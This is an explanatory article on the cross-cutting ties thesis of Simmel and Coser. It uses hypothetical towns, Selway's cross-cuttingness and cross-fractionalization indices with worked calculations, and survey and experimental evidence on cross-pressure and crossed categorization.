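# Coser's cross-cutting ties thesis: how overlapping memberships are said to dampen conflict, and what the evidence shows

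## What Simmel and Coser claimed

According to the cross-cutting ties thesis in the sociology of conflict, a society is less likely to split violently when its members belong to several groups whose boundaries cross. People who oppose each other in one dispute are then on the same side in another, and no single dispute covers everything that divides them. The German sociologist Georg Simmel supplied most of the ideas in the first decade of the twentieth century. In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser gave them the form that later writers cite.

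In social science, a *cleavage* is a line, such as religion, language or class, that divides a society into groups that may come into conflict. Two cleavages are *reinforcing* when they coincide, so that the same people are on opposite sides of both. They are *cross-cutting* when knowing a person's group on one does little to predict their group on the other.

Two hypothetical towns each have 1,000 households, half Catholic and half Protestant. Half the households in each town earn wages, and the other half own the workshops that employ them. Both towns are quarrelling over pay and over whether the council should fund a Catholic school. In Town A, every Catholic household earns wages and every Protestant household owns a workshop. In Town B, each faith is split evenly between workers and owners, giving four groups of 250 households. The relation of a Catholic working household to the other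 999 households in each town is as follows.

| Other households | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Allies in both quarrels | 499 | 249 |
| Allies over the school, opponents over pay | 0 | 250 |
| Opponents over the school, allies over pay | 0 | 250 |
| Opponents in both quarrels | 500 | 250 |

Each quarrel sets 500 households against 500 in both towns, and only how the quarrels overlap differs. A Catholic working household has a quarrel with 750 of its neighbours in Town B, compared with 500 in Town A, but only 250 of the 750 oppose it in every quarrel. A strike leader in Town A can appeal to the strikers' faith without losing any of them, while a strike leader in Town B who attacks the Protestants loses half the strikers.

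Real towns fall between these two, and political scientists later built indices to place them.

### Simmel's circles

Simmel's *Soziologie* (1908) has a chapter on conflict and another whose German title refers to the crossing of social circles. The second is known in English as "The Web of Group-Affiliations", and translations of both are in *Conflict* (1964, first published in 1955). An English text on conflict had appeared earlier in the *American Journal of Sociology*.

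In *The Sociology of Conflict. I* (1904), Simmel treated conflict as a way of being connected, because people who fight are dealing with each other, unlike people who are indifferent to each other. He thought a group without any internal opposition could not exist, and would have no life if it did. He also thought opposition makes some relationships bearable, since people can put up with a tyrannical or tactless associate if they can answer back, but would eventually break off the relationship if they had to keep silent.

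The chapter on circles is about how modern people become individuals, rather than about conflict. Coser (1977), in *The Significance of Simmel's Work*, summarised it as a contrast between two patterns of membership. Medieval circles were concentric. A craftsman belonged to a confederation of guilds only through his own guild. Modern circles intersect. A person's family, job and church draw on different sets of people, and few others have the same combination of memberships. The difference matters for peace because concentric memberships can multiply without crossing. Two members of one guild also belong to every larger body that contains it, so no larger membership divides them.

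People who belong to intersecting circles also commit less of themselves to each one. Nicholas Spykman, an early interpreter of Simmel, paraphrased the chapter in English in *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*. In his account, the medieval corporation absorbed the whole person, while a modern association requires a definite contribution to a definite purpose. Merchants are his clearest example of people who are both partners and opponents. They work together to influence commercial law and keep prices up, but they compete with one another for customers.

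Simmel thought that people who belong to several groups are less sure of where they stand than people who belong to only one. In Spykman's paraphrase, they face "waverings and uncertainties" and possibly a conflict of loyalties severe enough to threaten a split in the personality. Simmel thought this strain also made people more conscious of themselves as a unity. Later writers expected divided loyalties to moderate politics, but Simmel treated them mainly as a burden on the individual and a source of strength.

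The American sociologist Edward Alsworth Ross put the argument about peace more directly. In *The principles of sociology*, Ross (1920) wrote that society is "sewn together" by its inner conflicts. He compared a society's oppositions to waves from opposite shores of a lake, which cancel where crest meets trough and build where crest meets crest. A society with a dozen quarrels running in every direction might therefore be in less danger than a society with one. Coser later used "sewn together", in quotation marks, to describe Simmel's idea of a good society, in a passage that does not mention Ross.

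### Coser's argument

Coser starts from the claim that people in a large, loosely structured society belong to many groups and commit only part of themselves to each. He called this "segmental" participation. A weaver may belong to a union, a parish and a choir, none of which takes up the weaver's whole life.

Each of those groups has its own quarrels, so the weaver takes part in several and cannot commit fully to any one of them. Coser argued that, across a whole society, people spread their energies over many conflicts instead of concentrating them on one that splits the society in two.

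Opponents also change from quarrel to quarrel. People in a dispute look for allies, and because their groups have different purposes, an ally for one purpose may be an opponent for another. Coser emphasized this uniting effect of conflict, which he thought could draw isolated, apathetic or even hostile people into common associations. He concluded that in flexible societies multiple conflicts "crisscross each other and thereby prevent basic cleavages along one axis".

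The thesis depends most on the premise that people face different opponents in different conflicts. A Catholic weaver in Town A can also belong to a union, a parish and a choir, and divide their time among three sets of quarrels, but the same people will be in all three groups and the same people will be on the other side. Town B differs only in that the opponents change from one quarrel to the next. Coser also suggested a simpler rule, that the more conflicts a society has, the less intense each will be. Taken literally, that rule is wrong for Town A, where a third quarrel along the same line would presumably make matters worse. The rule holds only if the conflicts divide people along different lines, as in Ross's image of waves that cancel out when the crest of one meets the trough of another.

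The same pages also contain a separate argument that does not involve cross-cutting ties. When people are allowed to voice a claim as soon as they have one, hostility has no time to build up, and the dispute stays limited to what Coser called "the facts of the case". If a group forbids its members to quarrel, the eventual outbreak brings up every old grievance along with the new one. Open conflict also shows the parties how strong each of them is, so they can settle on new terms. All of this could happen in Town A if its council let workers strike and Catholics petition.

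Coser joined the two arguments under the heading of a "flexible" social structure, and he may have been right that crossing memberships and the freedom to complain usually go together. But combining them makes his thesis harder to test. If open societies with crossing memberships turn out to be peaceful, either feature could be the reason.

One condition that follows from Coser's argument is that society must tolerate conflict and give it regular channels, such as elections or collective bargaining today. Coser did not think that partial involvement guaranteed this, since some societies with such involvement still suppress antagonistic claims. They may instead offer what he called safety valves, substitute targets on which people can vent hostility without addressing its cause.

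The quarrels must also not call into question the values on which the system's legitimacy rests. People who accept the same courts and the same council can bargain over wages, but a dispute over whether the council has any right to govern challenges that shared acceptance. *A New Social Conflict on Globalisation-Related Issues in Germany* (2023) restates this as a general position of conflict theory, the tradition of Simmel, Coser and Ralf Dahrendorf: conflict helps to integrate a society as long as the parties respect its common rules.

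The remaining condition is peace with outsiders. Coser wrote that a group in continual struggle tends to claim its members' whole personalities, and that it suppresses disagreement or drives dissenters out. He was following Simmel, who observed in the second instalment of *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904) that groups at war are not tolerant. In peacetime, people who dislike each other can live side by side because each can go their own way. War forces them together, and they must then either get on completely or part.

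In Simmel's examples, the members who threaten a group in conflict are those inclined to compromise. In 1793 the English Whig party, already much reduced, grew stronger after losing its remaining mediators and waverers, because the resolute few could now follow a coherent and radical line. Persecuted religious minorities in seventeenth-century England rebuffed friendly approaches from the government, which would have tempted their more yielding members into compromise. Crossing memberships are supposed to dampen conflict through waverers, mediators and members with friends on the other side. If Simmel was right, a group that has begun to fight has a motive to get rid of these people, so crossing memberships restrain conflict least when a society most needs them to.

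Coser expected crossing memberships to produce more conflicts, each less dangerous, just as the household in Town B has more opponents than its counterpart in Town A but fewer who oppose it on every issue. He thought rigidity threatens a society because it lets hostility accumulate and then run along "one major line of cleavage". A count of strikes and protests is therefore a poor test of the thesis, which concerns how violent conflicts become and whether they merge into one.

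### Why a close tie can make a conflict worse

The same book also claims that "the closer the group, the more intense the conflict," which seems to contradict this. It is not obvious why more shared membership should make a society safer if shared membership can also make a fight more bitter.

Coser also took from Simmel the idea that conflict can be more bitter between people who have much in common, which Simmel illustrated with several cases. Old Hebrew law allowed a man two wives but forbade him to marry two sisters, and Simmel inferred that the lawgivers expected sisters to be more jealous of each other than strangers would be. Small neighbouring states with nearly identical interests, as in ancient Greece, often hated each other more than great nations with nothing in common. Soon after Protestants broke with Rome, Lutherans and Reformed were fighting over such fine points of doctrine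 that some said it was easier to side with the Papists. When Catholics in Bern needed somewhere to hold services in 1875, the pope refused to let them use the church of the Old Catholics, a group that had recently left Rome, but allowed them to use a Reformed one.

Simmel gave two explanations for why closeness can intensify conflict. The first is that people who are alike notice small differences more sharply, and because they are used to dealing with each other as whole persons, a dispute over one point draws in everything else. Strangers share only a single transaction, so their quarrel tends to stay confined to it. The second explanation requires only that the opponents belong to the same group, even if they are not alike. Each side then sees the other as both a rival and an enemy of the group, whose conduct endangers a unity they both value. Simmel thought this made quarrels inside a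 family, a trade union or a political faction especially bitter.

The two propositions are compatible if closeness refers to how much of a person is involved in one group. At one extreme, a family or sect involves the whole person and discourages open quarrels. Occasions for hostility are frequent, but outbreaks are rare and severe. At the other extreme, Simmel's association of merchants involves only a small part of each member and can withstand constant friction. Coser traced the intensity of conflict in close groups to stored-up grievances and the involvement of the whole personality. Many partial memberships, with freedom to complain, remove both causes. On this reading, the thesis implies that it is better to have many limited ties, and that strong ties have drawbacks as well as benefits.

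Some cases do not fit this solution, including one of Simmel's own. In England after the Norman conquest, two peoples shared a territory, practical interests and a common civic idea, yet hated each other more bitterly than complete strangers could have done. Their common membership probably did not help because their interests in power were, in Simmel's words, "absolutely hostile". Rule and land largely followed the same line as descent, as in Town A, so the two peoples had one shared membership but several coinciding divisions. This explanation is plausible, but Simmel did not offer it.

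Marriage is harder to classify. A marriage between a Catholic and a Protestant connects two sides of a cleavage, so it ought to give both families a reason to keep the peace. But marriage is also the most absorbing relationship most people have, so by the rule about closeness, a quarrel that divides the couple should be unusually bitter. Coser does not settle which effect prevails, so the question has to be answered by studying cases.

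### Cleavages on paper and ties between people

Much of the literature conflates two meanings of crossing memberships. The first is the structure of cleavages, or how a population is distributed over categories such as faith and class, which a census alone can show. The second is the *cross-cutting tie*, an actual relationship or shared membership, such as a marriage, workplace or club, that joins people on opposite sides of a cleavage.

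Cross-cutting cleavages and personal ties between groups can each exist without the other. Suppose that in Town B the Catholic weavers work in one mill and the Protestant weavers in another, each with its own union. Religion and class still cross perfectly, but there may be no friendships between Catholics and Protestants. In Town A, where the cleavages coincide completely, Protestant owners and Catholic workers are together in every workshop six days a week.

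Recent restatements of the thesis mostly concern how cleavages are structured. *Polarization of Climate Politics Results from Partisan Sorting* (2020), a study of Finnish Twitter users, cites Coser for the idea that non-overlapping cleavages create pressures that balance each other. These pressures weaken as the cleavages align, until at the extreme two hostile camps have nothing left to agree on. *Unpacking polarization* (2024) similarly argues that political antagonism need not endanger a democracy so long as it does not all lie along the same dividing line. Anthropologists who worked among the Nuer and the Tonga in Africa focused instead on ties created by marriage, which gave people in-laws in the enemy camp.

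Political scientists including David Truman in *The Governmental Process* (1951), Robert Dahl in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) and Seymour Martin Lipset in *Political Man* (1960) used the idea to explain why some democracies are stable. Arend Lijphart replied in the late 1960s that a society can be stable without crossing ties if its leaders cooperate. His main case was the Netherlands, where for much of the twentieth century Catholics, orthodox Calvinists, socialists and liberals lived largely in separate blocs, with their own newspapers, unions and broadcasters. The country was still peaceful, and Lijphart credited the leaders of the blocs, who bargained with one another, shared out public money and offices in proportion, and avoided outvoting any bloc on matters it considered vital.

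This is a serious objection to the claim that ties are necessary. It is a weaker objection to the claim about structure, because the Catholic and Calvinist blocs each contained both workers and employers. Class and religion therefore cut across each other in the Netherlands, even though few friendships crossed between blocs. Lijphart's reply also leaves open whether ties help where leaders do not cooperate.

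Coser was vague about what people with cross-cutting ties do that keeps a quarrel from turning violent. Later research has examined four mechanisms. The first is divided loyalty within one person. A Catholic weaver whose union and parish want opposite things may soften a position or stay at home. The second is the difficulty of recruitment, since anyone organising a Catholic revolt in Town B must persuade Catholic owners to fight beside the workers who strike against them. Both could follow from the structure of cleavages even if Catholics and Protestants never spoke. The other two mechanisms, go-betweens and everyday local contact, require actual ties between the groups. A man whose sister has married into the other camp has a reason to carry an offer and some chance of a hearing. Neighbours who meet through workplaces, markets and clubs can check a rumour about the other side before anyone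 acts on it.

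## Measuring how far two divisions cross

Most statistical studies of diversity and conflict describe a country's divisions with a single number, ethnic fractionalization, which is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different ethnic groups. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squares of each group's share of the population. Two equal groups give 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as groups become smaller and more numerous.

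A count of this kind cannot test Coser's thesis because it uses one cleavage at a time. Town A and Town B both score 0.5 on religion and 0.5 on class, although the two cleavages coincide in Town A and cross in Town B. Even with both scores in a statistical model, a researcher needs a table of religion against class to tell the towns apart. Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, raised this objection to a decade of research on economic growth and civil war, and compared two indices calculated from such a table.

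### Counting pairs

Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed the older index in *The Analysis of Political Cleavages* (1970). This index, which Selway calls cross-fractionalization (CF), is the share of all pairs of people whom one cleavage puts together and the other puts apart, such as a Catholic worker and a Catholic owner.

In a large population there is no need to list the pairs. Let p_x be the share of people in each group on the first cleavage, p_y the share in each group on the second, and p_xy the share in each combination of the two. Two people picked at random are together on the first cleavage with probability Σp_x², and together on both with probability Σp_xy². Subtracting gives the pairs who are together on the first cleavage but apart on the second, Σp_x² − Σp_xy². The same step from the other side gives Σp_y² − Σp_xy², and the sum of the two is the index:

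CF = Σp_x² + Σp_y² − 2Σp_xy²

Selway tried the indices on imaginary societies named after planets. Each has two ethnic groups, Blue and Green, and two religions, Alpha and Beta.

| Share of population | Blue Alpha | Blue Beta | Green Alpha | Green Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Jupiter | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Mercury | 8% | 32% | 12% | 48% |

Saturn has the structure of Town A, and Jupiter that of Town B. Mercury's groups are unequal, but one Blue in five is Alpha and so is one Green in five, so a person's ethnicity gives no clue to their religion. The CF scores are:

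- Saturn: 0.5 + 0.5 − 2(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0
- Jupiter: 0.5 + 0.5 − 2(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5
- Mercury: (0.4² + 0.6²) + (0.2² + 0.8²) − 2(0.08² + 0.32² + 0.12² + 0.48²) = 0.52 + 0.68 − 0.71 = 0.49

Jupiter's score matches the earlier table for Town B, where 500 of a household's 999 neighbours were allies in one quarrel and opponents in the other.

### Comparing a society with chance

Selway's own index, cross-cuttingness (CC), uses the chi-square test of independence, a standard way to check whether two classifications are related. The observed count, O, is the number of people in each cell of the table. The expected count, E, is the number there would be if the two cleavages were unrelated: the row's share times the column's share times the number of people, n. In a Mercury of 1,000 people, 40% are Blue and 20% are Alpha, so the expected number of Blue Alphas is 0.4 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 80. The chi-square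 statistic adds up the gaps over all the cells:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

This total grows with the number of people and the size of the table. Selway therefore divides it by n × m, where m is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, minus one. The square root of the result is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated cleavages to 1 for the strongest possible association. Subtracting it from 1 makes a high score mean more crossing:

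CC = 1 − √(χ² / (n × m))

With 1,000 people, Saturn has an expected count of 250 in every cell and observed counts of 500, 0, 0 and 500. Each cell adds 250² / 250 = 250 to χ², which totals 1,000, so V is 1 and CC is 0. In Jupiter and Mercury, every observed count equals its expected count, so χ² is 0 and CC is 1.

Selway also altered Mercury so that 80% of the Blues were Alpha instead of 20%, and left the Greens unchanged. The observed counts become 320, 80, 120 and 480, against expected counts of 176, 224, 264 and 336. Each observed count differs from its expected count by 144, so χ² is about 351 and CC is 0.41. The table also includes a simpler measure, subgroup fractionalization, which applies the ordinary fractionalization formula to the four combinations.

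| Society | CC | CF | Subgroup fractionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Jupiter | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Mercury | 1 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Mercury, with 80% of Blues Alpha | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

### Why the scores disagree

CF depends on the number and size of the groups as well as on how they line up. Suppose a society has ten equally sized ethnic groups and ten equally sized religions, and ethnicity is independent of religion. CC is 1, but CF is only 0.18, because most pairs of people differ in both ethnicity and religion. If instead 90% of people belong to one ethnic group and 90% to one religion, again independently, CC is still 1 and CF is 0.30, because most pairs share both.

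CF can also be fairly high when there is only one division. If every Blue in Saturn converts to Beta, the whole society shares a religion, and CF rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as in Jupiter, which has two divisions that might cross. CC is undefined for the converted Saturn because m is zero.

Selway used that conversion to argue against counting subgroups. Saturn has two subgroups of 50% both before and after the conversion, so subgroup fractionalization stays at 0.5 even though a religious division has vanished. The formula uses only the sizes of the subgroups, not which groups they combine. Researchers also usually read a high fractionalization score as a sign of danger, which would make Jupiter riskier than Saturn, the reverse of what Coser expected.

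Selway turned the point into an axiom that a measure of crossing must change whenever a subgroup changes in size. Taken literally, this would rule out CC too, because CC is 1 in both Jupiter and Mercury even though every subgroup differs in size between them. His label for the axiom, "subgroup identity sensitivity", describes a weaker, reasonable requirement, which CC meets.

The right index depends on which version of the thesis is being tested. CF comes closer to Coser's picture because it counts pairs of people who are opponents in one dispute and allies in another. CC is better for testing whether two cleavages line up, regardless of group size.

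### Selway's dataset

For decades researchers had an index but almost no data to apply it to. Selway found only two uses of Rae and Taylor's measure in political science, both comparing attitudes in cities in the early 1970s. Many censuses do not ask about ethnicity or race, and those that do seldom release individual answers. Selway therefore built the tables from nine survey sources, including the World Values Survey and the Afrobarometer, in which people report their own language, religion and income.

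The dataset covers 128 countries and five cleavages: race, language (as a proxy for ethnicity), religion, region and income. CC and CF each measure two cleavages at a time. In the archived dataset of the same name, Selway (2010) gives South Africa as an example of a country where race and income cross very little, because whites have much higher average incomes than blacks.

The data cover all 25 countries of Western Europe but only 20 of 46 in sub-Saharan Africa. They include 37 of the 61 countries where a civil or ethnic war began between 1946 and 2008. Survey teams have trouble working in countries at war, so some of the cases most relevant to the thesis are missing.

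Across countries, CC for language and religion correlates at only 0.32 with CF and 0.31 with ordinary ethnic fractionalization, so neither measure can substitute for CC.

Selway's worked example is Switzerland, where a 1996 survey recorded the language and religion of 1,088 people. German and French speakers include plenty of both Protestants and Catholics, but 185 of the 188 Italian speakers are Catholic, compared with the 106 expected if language and religion were unrelated. With a χ² of 381.20 and five language groups, CC is 1 − √(381.20 / (1,088 × 4)) = 0.704.

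Seven people affect the middling score more than the Italian speakers, to whom Selway attributes it. The seven speak none of the main languages at home and are Muslim, Orthodox or Hindu. The formula for χ² divides by the expected counts, which are close to zero in these people's cells, so they account for 44% of χ². The choice of categories also affects m. Restricting the table to German, French and Italian speakers who are Protestant or Catholic (1,027 of the 1,088 people) lowers m from 4 to 1 and CC to 0.57, while CF rises only from 0.46 to 0.47.

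That drop is larger than most gaps between regions of the world. For ethnicity and religion, CC averages 0.61 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet bloc, 0.71 in Western Europe, North America and Oceania, and 0.90 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Small differences between countries therefore mean little, though large ones are more informative. Israel, where most Arabic speakers are Muslim and nearly all Hebrew speakers are Jewish, has a very low score.

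Latin America's high average also needs careful interpretation. Selway attributes it to the strength of Catholicism across the region. Because most people there share a religion, knowing someone's ethnicity does little to predict their religion. This is quite different from the situation Coser described, in which people have many quarrels with changing opponents.

A high CC score means that, in the country as a whole, knowing a person's ethnic group is little help in guessing their religion. A movement that recruited evenly from one ethnic group would therefore contain about the same mix of religions as the population. The score does not show whether religion matters to any of those recruits, or whether they know anyone from another ethnic group.

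### Ties, places and inseparable identities

Neither formula includes friendship or marriage. In *The conceptualization and measurement of ethnic and religious divisions*, Gisselquist and McDoom (2015) compared CC with seven other measures, using individual census records from Mindanao, the southern part of the Philippines, where Muslim separatists have fought the government for decades. Across 375 municipalities in 2000, CC had a correlation of 0.57 with an index of marriage between the Moro, the area's Muslim ethnic groups, and settlers from elsewhere in the Philippines. The two tend to rise together, but about two thirds of the variation in intermarriage has no linear relation to CC. Marriage may also be a cause of crossing, for instance when a settler converts to Islam to marry. To test whether ties through marriage reduce conflict, it would be better to count marriages than to rely on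 CC.

A national score also doesn't always reflect how people live locally. Jupiter would still score 1 if each of its four subgroups had a valley to itself. In Mindanao, CC for ethnicity and religion in 2000 was 0.31 for the whole area, but averaged 0.42 across provinces and 0.58 across municipalities. The local averages suggest less division, but they exclude places where everyone has the same religion or the same ethnicity, because those places have no CC score. Only 2,145 of the 10,019 barangays (villages and neighbourhoods, the smallest units of government) had a score. In the rest, many people had few or no neighbours on the other side of the religious or ethnic divide.

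The indices also assume that the two cleavages are separate. Malaysia's constitution defines Malays as Muslims, so being Malay and being Muslim largely coincide by definition. A low score there could mean that two divisions reinforce each other, or that the researcher has counted one identity twice. Selway's *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (2010) concedes that in such countries "we cannot know whether a measure of cross-cuttingness is meaningful".

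### Structure and salience

The most serious gap in CC is that it gives every cleavage the same weight, regardless of salience, or how much a membership matters to people at a given moment. As Gisselquist and McDoom point out, Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda share a language, a culture and a religion but feel their differences very strongly. A shared religion would do little for peace if people thought of themselves as Hutu or Tutsi first.

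Political scientists disagree about how salient the second cleavage needs to be. Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1972 that it has to matter politically, because people gain no allies from a religious difference that everyone treats as private. Robert Dahl had argued in 1966 that crossing encourages conciliation only if some cleavages matter less than others. Both could be right if the second cleavage has to matter, but less than the first.

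In *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflicts*, Gordon, Le Bihan and Landa (2015) tested these intuitions with a mathematical model. Three factions hold positions on two issues, and the two closest factions form a government and set policy halfway between their positions. Changing the relative importance of the issues sometimes made the excluded faction more disaffected and sometimes less, so neither intuition seems to hold in general.

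CF and CC both record whether people are in the same group, but not how far apart the groups are. In one of the model's examples, no two factions agree on anything, so Rae and Taylor's measure is zero, and the excluded faction is 2.9 units from the government's policy. If that faction moderates its position on one issue and so comes to agree with one member of the government, the measure rises to 1/3 and the distance falls to 2.5. But if it also moves to an extreme on the other issue, the distance rises to 3.5, and the measure is still 1/3.

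Salience can also change much faster than structure. Selway found that scores barely changed in most countries surveyed in more than one year. A nearly constant score might help explain why one country is more prone to wars and riots than another, but it cannot explain when they start. Robertson and Pop-Eleches, in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, suggest one link between structure and salience. They surveyed 2,700 people in Kyrgyzstan in 2010 and 2011, starting a few months after a major outbreak of ethnic violence, and argue that the structure of cleavages affects how people respond when politicians offer alliances along one line or another.

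Researchers have tried to measure salience directly, for example by analysing the content of newspapers in Africa and India. Selway suggested that such estimates could one day be combined with the indices, but the scores in the 2011 dataset give the same weight to a division that people would kill over and one they hardly notice.

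## Divided loyalties in the individual

Scores for how far two cleavages cross describe a whole population, but the crossing can affect a conflict only through what people do. The simplest route is divided loyalty within one person. For example, a Catholic weaver in Town B may belong to a union that is about to strike against members of the weaver's own parish. The weaver may soften their position, stay at home, or join the picket while still thinking fairly well of the Catholic owners.

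These responses involve two different effects. *Cross-pressure* is the conflict a person feels when their groups take opposite sides in a dispute, and it changes that person's own conduct. *Crossed categorization* concerns how people judge others who share one of their groups but not another. A Catholic weaver whose union and parish agree about the strike feels no cross-pressure, but still has to judge an owner who is also Catholic. Political scientists have mostly studied cross-pressure through surveys, while psychologists have studied crossed categorization through experiments.

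### Staying at home

Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. In *The People's Choice* (1944), they reported that voters whose backgrounds pulled them towards different parties decided later and took less interest in the election.

The political scientist Diana Mutz looked instead at the people with whom voters discuss politics. In *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (2002), she found that Americans who met more disagreement in these discussions took less part in politics. Some were ambivalent because they had heard arguments for both sides, but Mutz thought the main reason was that taking a side could put their relationships at risk. In *Cross-cutting Social Networks*, published the same year, she found that people who heard opposing views knew more of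 the reasons for them and were more tolerant.

Later research has not confirmed the drop in participation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Cross-Cutting Exposure on Political Participation* (Matthes et al., 2019) combined 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants and found no significant relationship between the two. Most of this research concerns ordinary disagreement in peaceful democracies, where choosing a side has few consequences. It is therefore weak evidence about the weaver's choice, and even weaker evidence about what people do when a quarrel is turning violent.

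If cross-pressure does keep people at home, it favors peace when a strike or revolt needs large numbers. But when a determined minority can act alone, the people who withdraw may be those who would have argued for compromise. Simmel's Whigs became more radical in this way after losing their waverers.

### How people judge partial outsiders

Jean-Claude Deschamps and Willem Doise gave psychologists their standard hypothesis in *Crossed category memberships in intergroup relations* (1978). They assumed that dividing people into two groups makes each group look more uniform, and more different from the other, than it is. A second division that cuts across the first should weaken both impressions, because it splits the subject's own group and puts some outsiders in a group with the subject. They therefore expected bias to shrink or disappear.

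A typical experiment draws subjects' attention to two of their memberships and asks them to rate four kinds of people: those who share both memberships with them, those who share only the first, those who share only the second, and those who share neither. In the usual result, called *additive*, people who share both get the best ratings, people who share neither get the worst, and the other two kinds fall in between, so sharing one membership partly offsets not sharing the other.

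Other patterns are possible. *Crossed categorization outside the lab* (Grigoryan, 2020) lists those that psychologists have proposed, with weights that show the shape of each. The table below applies them to a Catholic worker's opinions, assuming that religion matters to the worker at least as much as class. The last two columns, calculated from the weights, give the difference between the worker's average opinion of Catholics and of Protestants, first in Town A, where faith and class coincide, then in Town B, where they cross.

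| Pattern | Catholic worker | Catholic owner | Protestant worker | Protestant owner | Gap in Town A | Gap in Town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Only religion counts | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One shared group is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 2 |
| Both groups must be shared | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Class counts only among Catholics | 4 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 6 | 4 |
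| Class counts only among Protestants | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 6 | 4 |

The weights can be compared within a row but not between rows. The gap between the faiths is smaller in Town B in every row except the second. The additive pattern is therefore enough for Coser's thesis, which compares a society whose divisions cross with one whose divisions coincide. The worker in Town B need not feel any differently about Protestants, because class hostility there does not fall on the same people as religious hostility.

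Deschamps and Doise made a stronger prediction, that adding class would narrow the gap between the worker's ratings of Catholics and Protestants. If religion were the only division, the worker would rate Catholics +1 and Protestants −1, a gap of 2. Adding class in the additive pattern leaves that gap at 2. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to calm a religious conflict by encouraging a new identity that cuts across it, because under the additive pattern the religious gap would stay as wide as before.

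### What the experiments found

Two papers combined the early experiments. *A Theoretical Analysis of Crossed Categorization Effects* (Urban and Miller, 1998) found the additive pattern overall, but one category tended to dominate when the two differed in importance. *The effects of crossed categorization on intergroup evaluations* (Migdal, Hewstone and Mullen, 1998) tested eleven models against the data. The model based on Deschamps and Doise did best, with predictions that were statistically significant and of "moderate magnitude".

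Neither result shows that crossing reduces bias below the level a single division produces. The same three psychologists made that comparison in *Crossed categorization versus simple categorization and intergroup evaluations* (2001). Bias against people who shared one group with the participant was lower than bias in the single-division experiments, but bias against people who shared neither group was higher. Whether crossing reduced bias therefore depended on which of the two comparisons a researcher used.

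In *Moderation of Intergroup Memory Bias via Crossed Categorization*, Crisp and Farr (2004) interpreted earlier tests as showing that people who share one group with the subject usually fare no better than people known only as outsiders. They suggested this happens because negative information attracts more attention than positive information, so the unshared group outweighs the shared one.

Crisp and Farr argued that most experiments had not tested Deschamps and Doise's question, which was whether the original division loses its force. They therefore had 42 women students estimate how many shapes on a slide were red or blue, and told all of them that they were better at judging red. Some were also told that they were better at judging circles than four-sided shapes. The students then wrote about people who were good at blue, at blue and circles, or at blue and four-sided shapes. Finally,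 they read personality profiles of one "red" and one "blue" person and recalled what they could.

Bias was measured by how many traits the students recalled that favoured their own side, meaning good traits of the red person and bad traits of the blue one. They recalled an average of 1.87 such traits with colour alone, 1.50 when the blue people shared their circle group, and 2.42 when the blue people shared no group with them. This fits the hypothesis, but each condition had only 12 to 15 students. With colour alone, the students recalled almost as many traits that went against their side (1.77), so there was hardly any bias to reduce.

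In *The crossed-categorization hypothesis*, Vescio, Judd and Kwan (2004) tested whether crossing group memberships reduces both the tendency to sort people into groups and bias between those groups. Crossing weakened the tendency to sort people but did not reduce bias. If that result is general, making group distinctions less sharp is not enough to make people less biased.

### Sharing money

Ratings may not predict how people treat each other when something is at stake. In *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context*, Imada, Ito and colleagues (2024) gave students at an American university two invented memberships, supposedly based on their taste in paintings and how they estimated numbers of dots. Each student then imagined having 300 cents and decided how much to send to a partner, who would receive double that amount. The partner faced the same choice, so the pair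 would end up with the most money if both sent everything, but each would gain by keeping their own. The analysis covered 367 students.

| Groups the partner shares | Average sent (cents) | Average expected from partner (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 209 | 201 |
| Dots only | 181 | 165 |
| Paintings only | 170 | 153 |
| Neither | 168 | 145 |

Imada and colleagues compared two theories. In the first, people see a partner from any shared group as likely to return a favour, so sharing one group should have as much effect as sharing two. In the second, each shared group adds to the effect, which is how the researchers interpreted their result. But the figures look closer to the row of the earlier table in which both groups must be shared. Partners who shared one group received 176 cents on average, 33 fewer than those who shared both and only 8 more than those who shared neither. Sharing the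 paintings group alone made no significant difference.

If the students' behaviour carried over unchanged to a society like Town B, crossing the two groups would cut the 41-cent gap between insiders and outsiders to 15 cents along one line of division and 26 cents along the other. But this would spread distrust more evenly without reducing it. The average amount sent would fall from 188 cents to 182, because there would be fewer full insiders, who are sent the most.

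Students sent more to partners from whom they expected more, and how strongly they identified with a group made no detectable difference. They seem to have treated a shared membership partly as a clue to how the partner would behave. But the money was hypothetical and the groups had no history, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to shared memberships before their groups have fought than after.

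### More than two memberships

Two people can belong to some of the same groups and differ on others. Grigoryan surveyed 524 people from six ethnic groups in Russia, each of whom read ten short descriptions of strangers. One was Svetlana, a 25-year-old Russian Muslim who was born in Russia, spoke fluent Russian, had no higher education and worked as a skilled professional. The descriptions varied in eight characteristics. Respondents rated how much they liked each person and how much they would want them as a neighbour, on a scale from 0 to 10.

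Each shared membership raised the rating by 0.55 points, in a nearly straight line. Part of that increase came from status, because more than nine in ten respondents had a university-level education, so strangers who shared their education were also people whom most respondents rated highly. With the characteristics of both parties held constant, the increase was 0.37 points. Sharing a religion raised the rating by 0.78 points and sharing an ethnic group by 0.74, so a shared religion almost exactly offset a difference in ethnic group. Sharing a gender made no significant difference.

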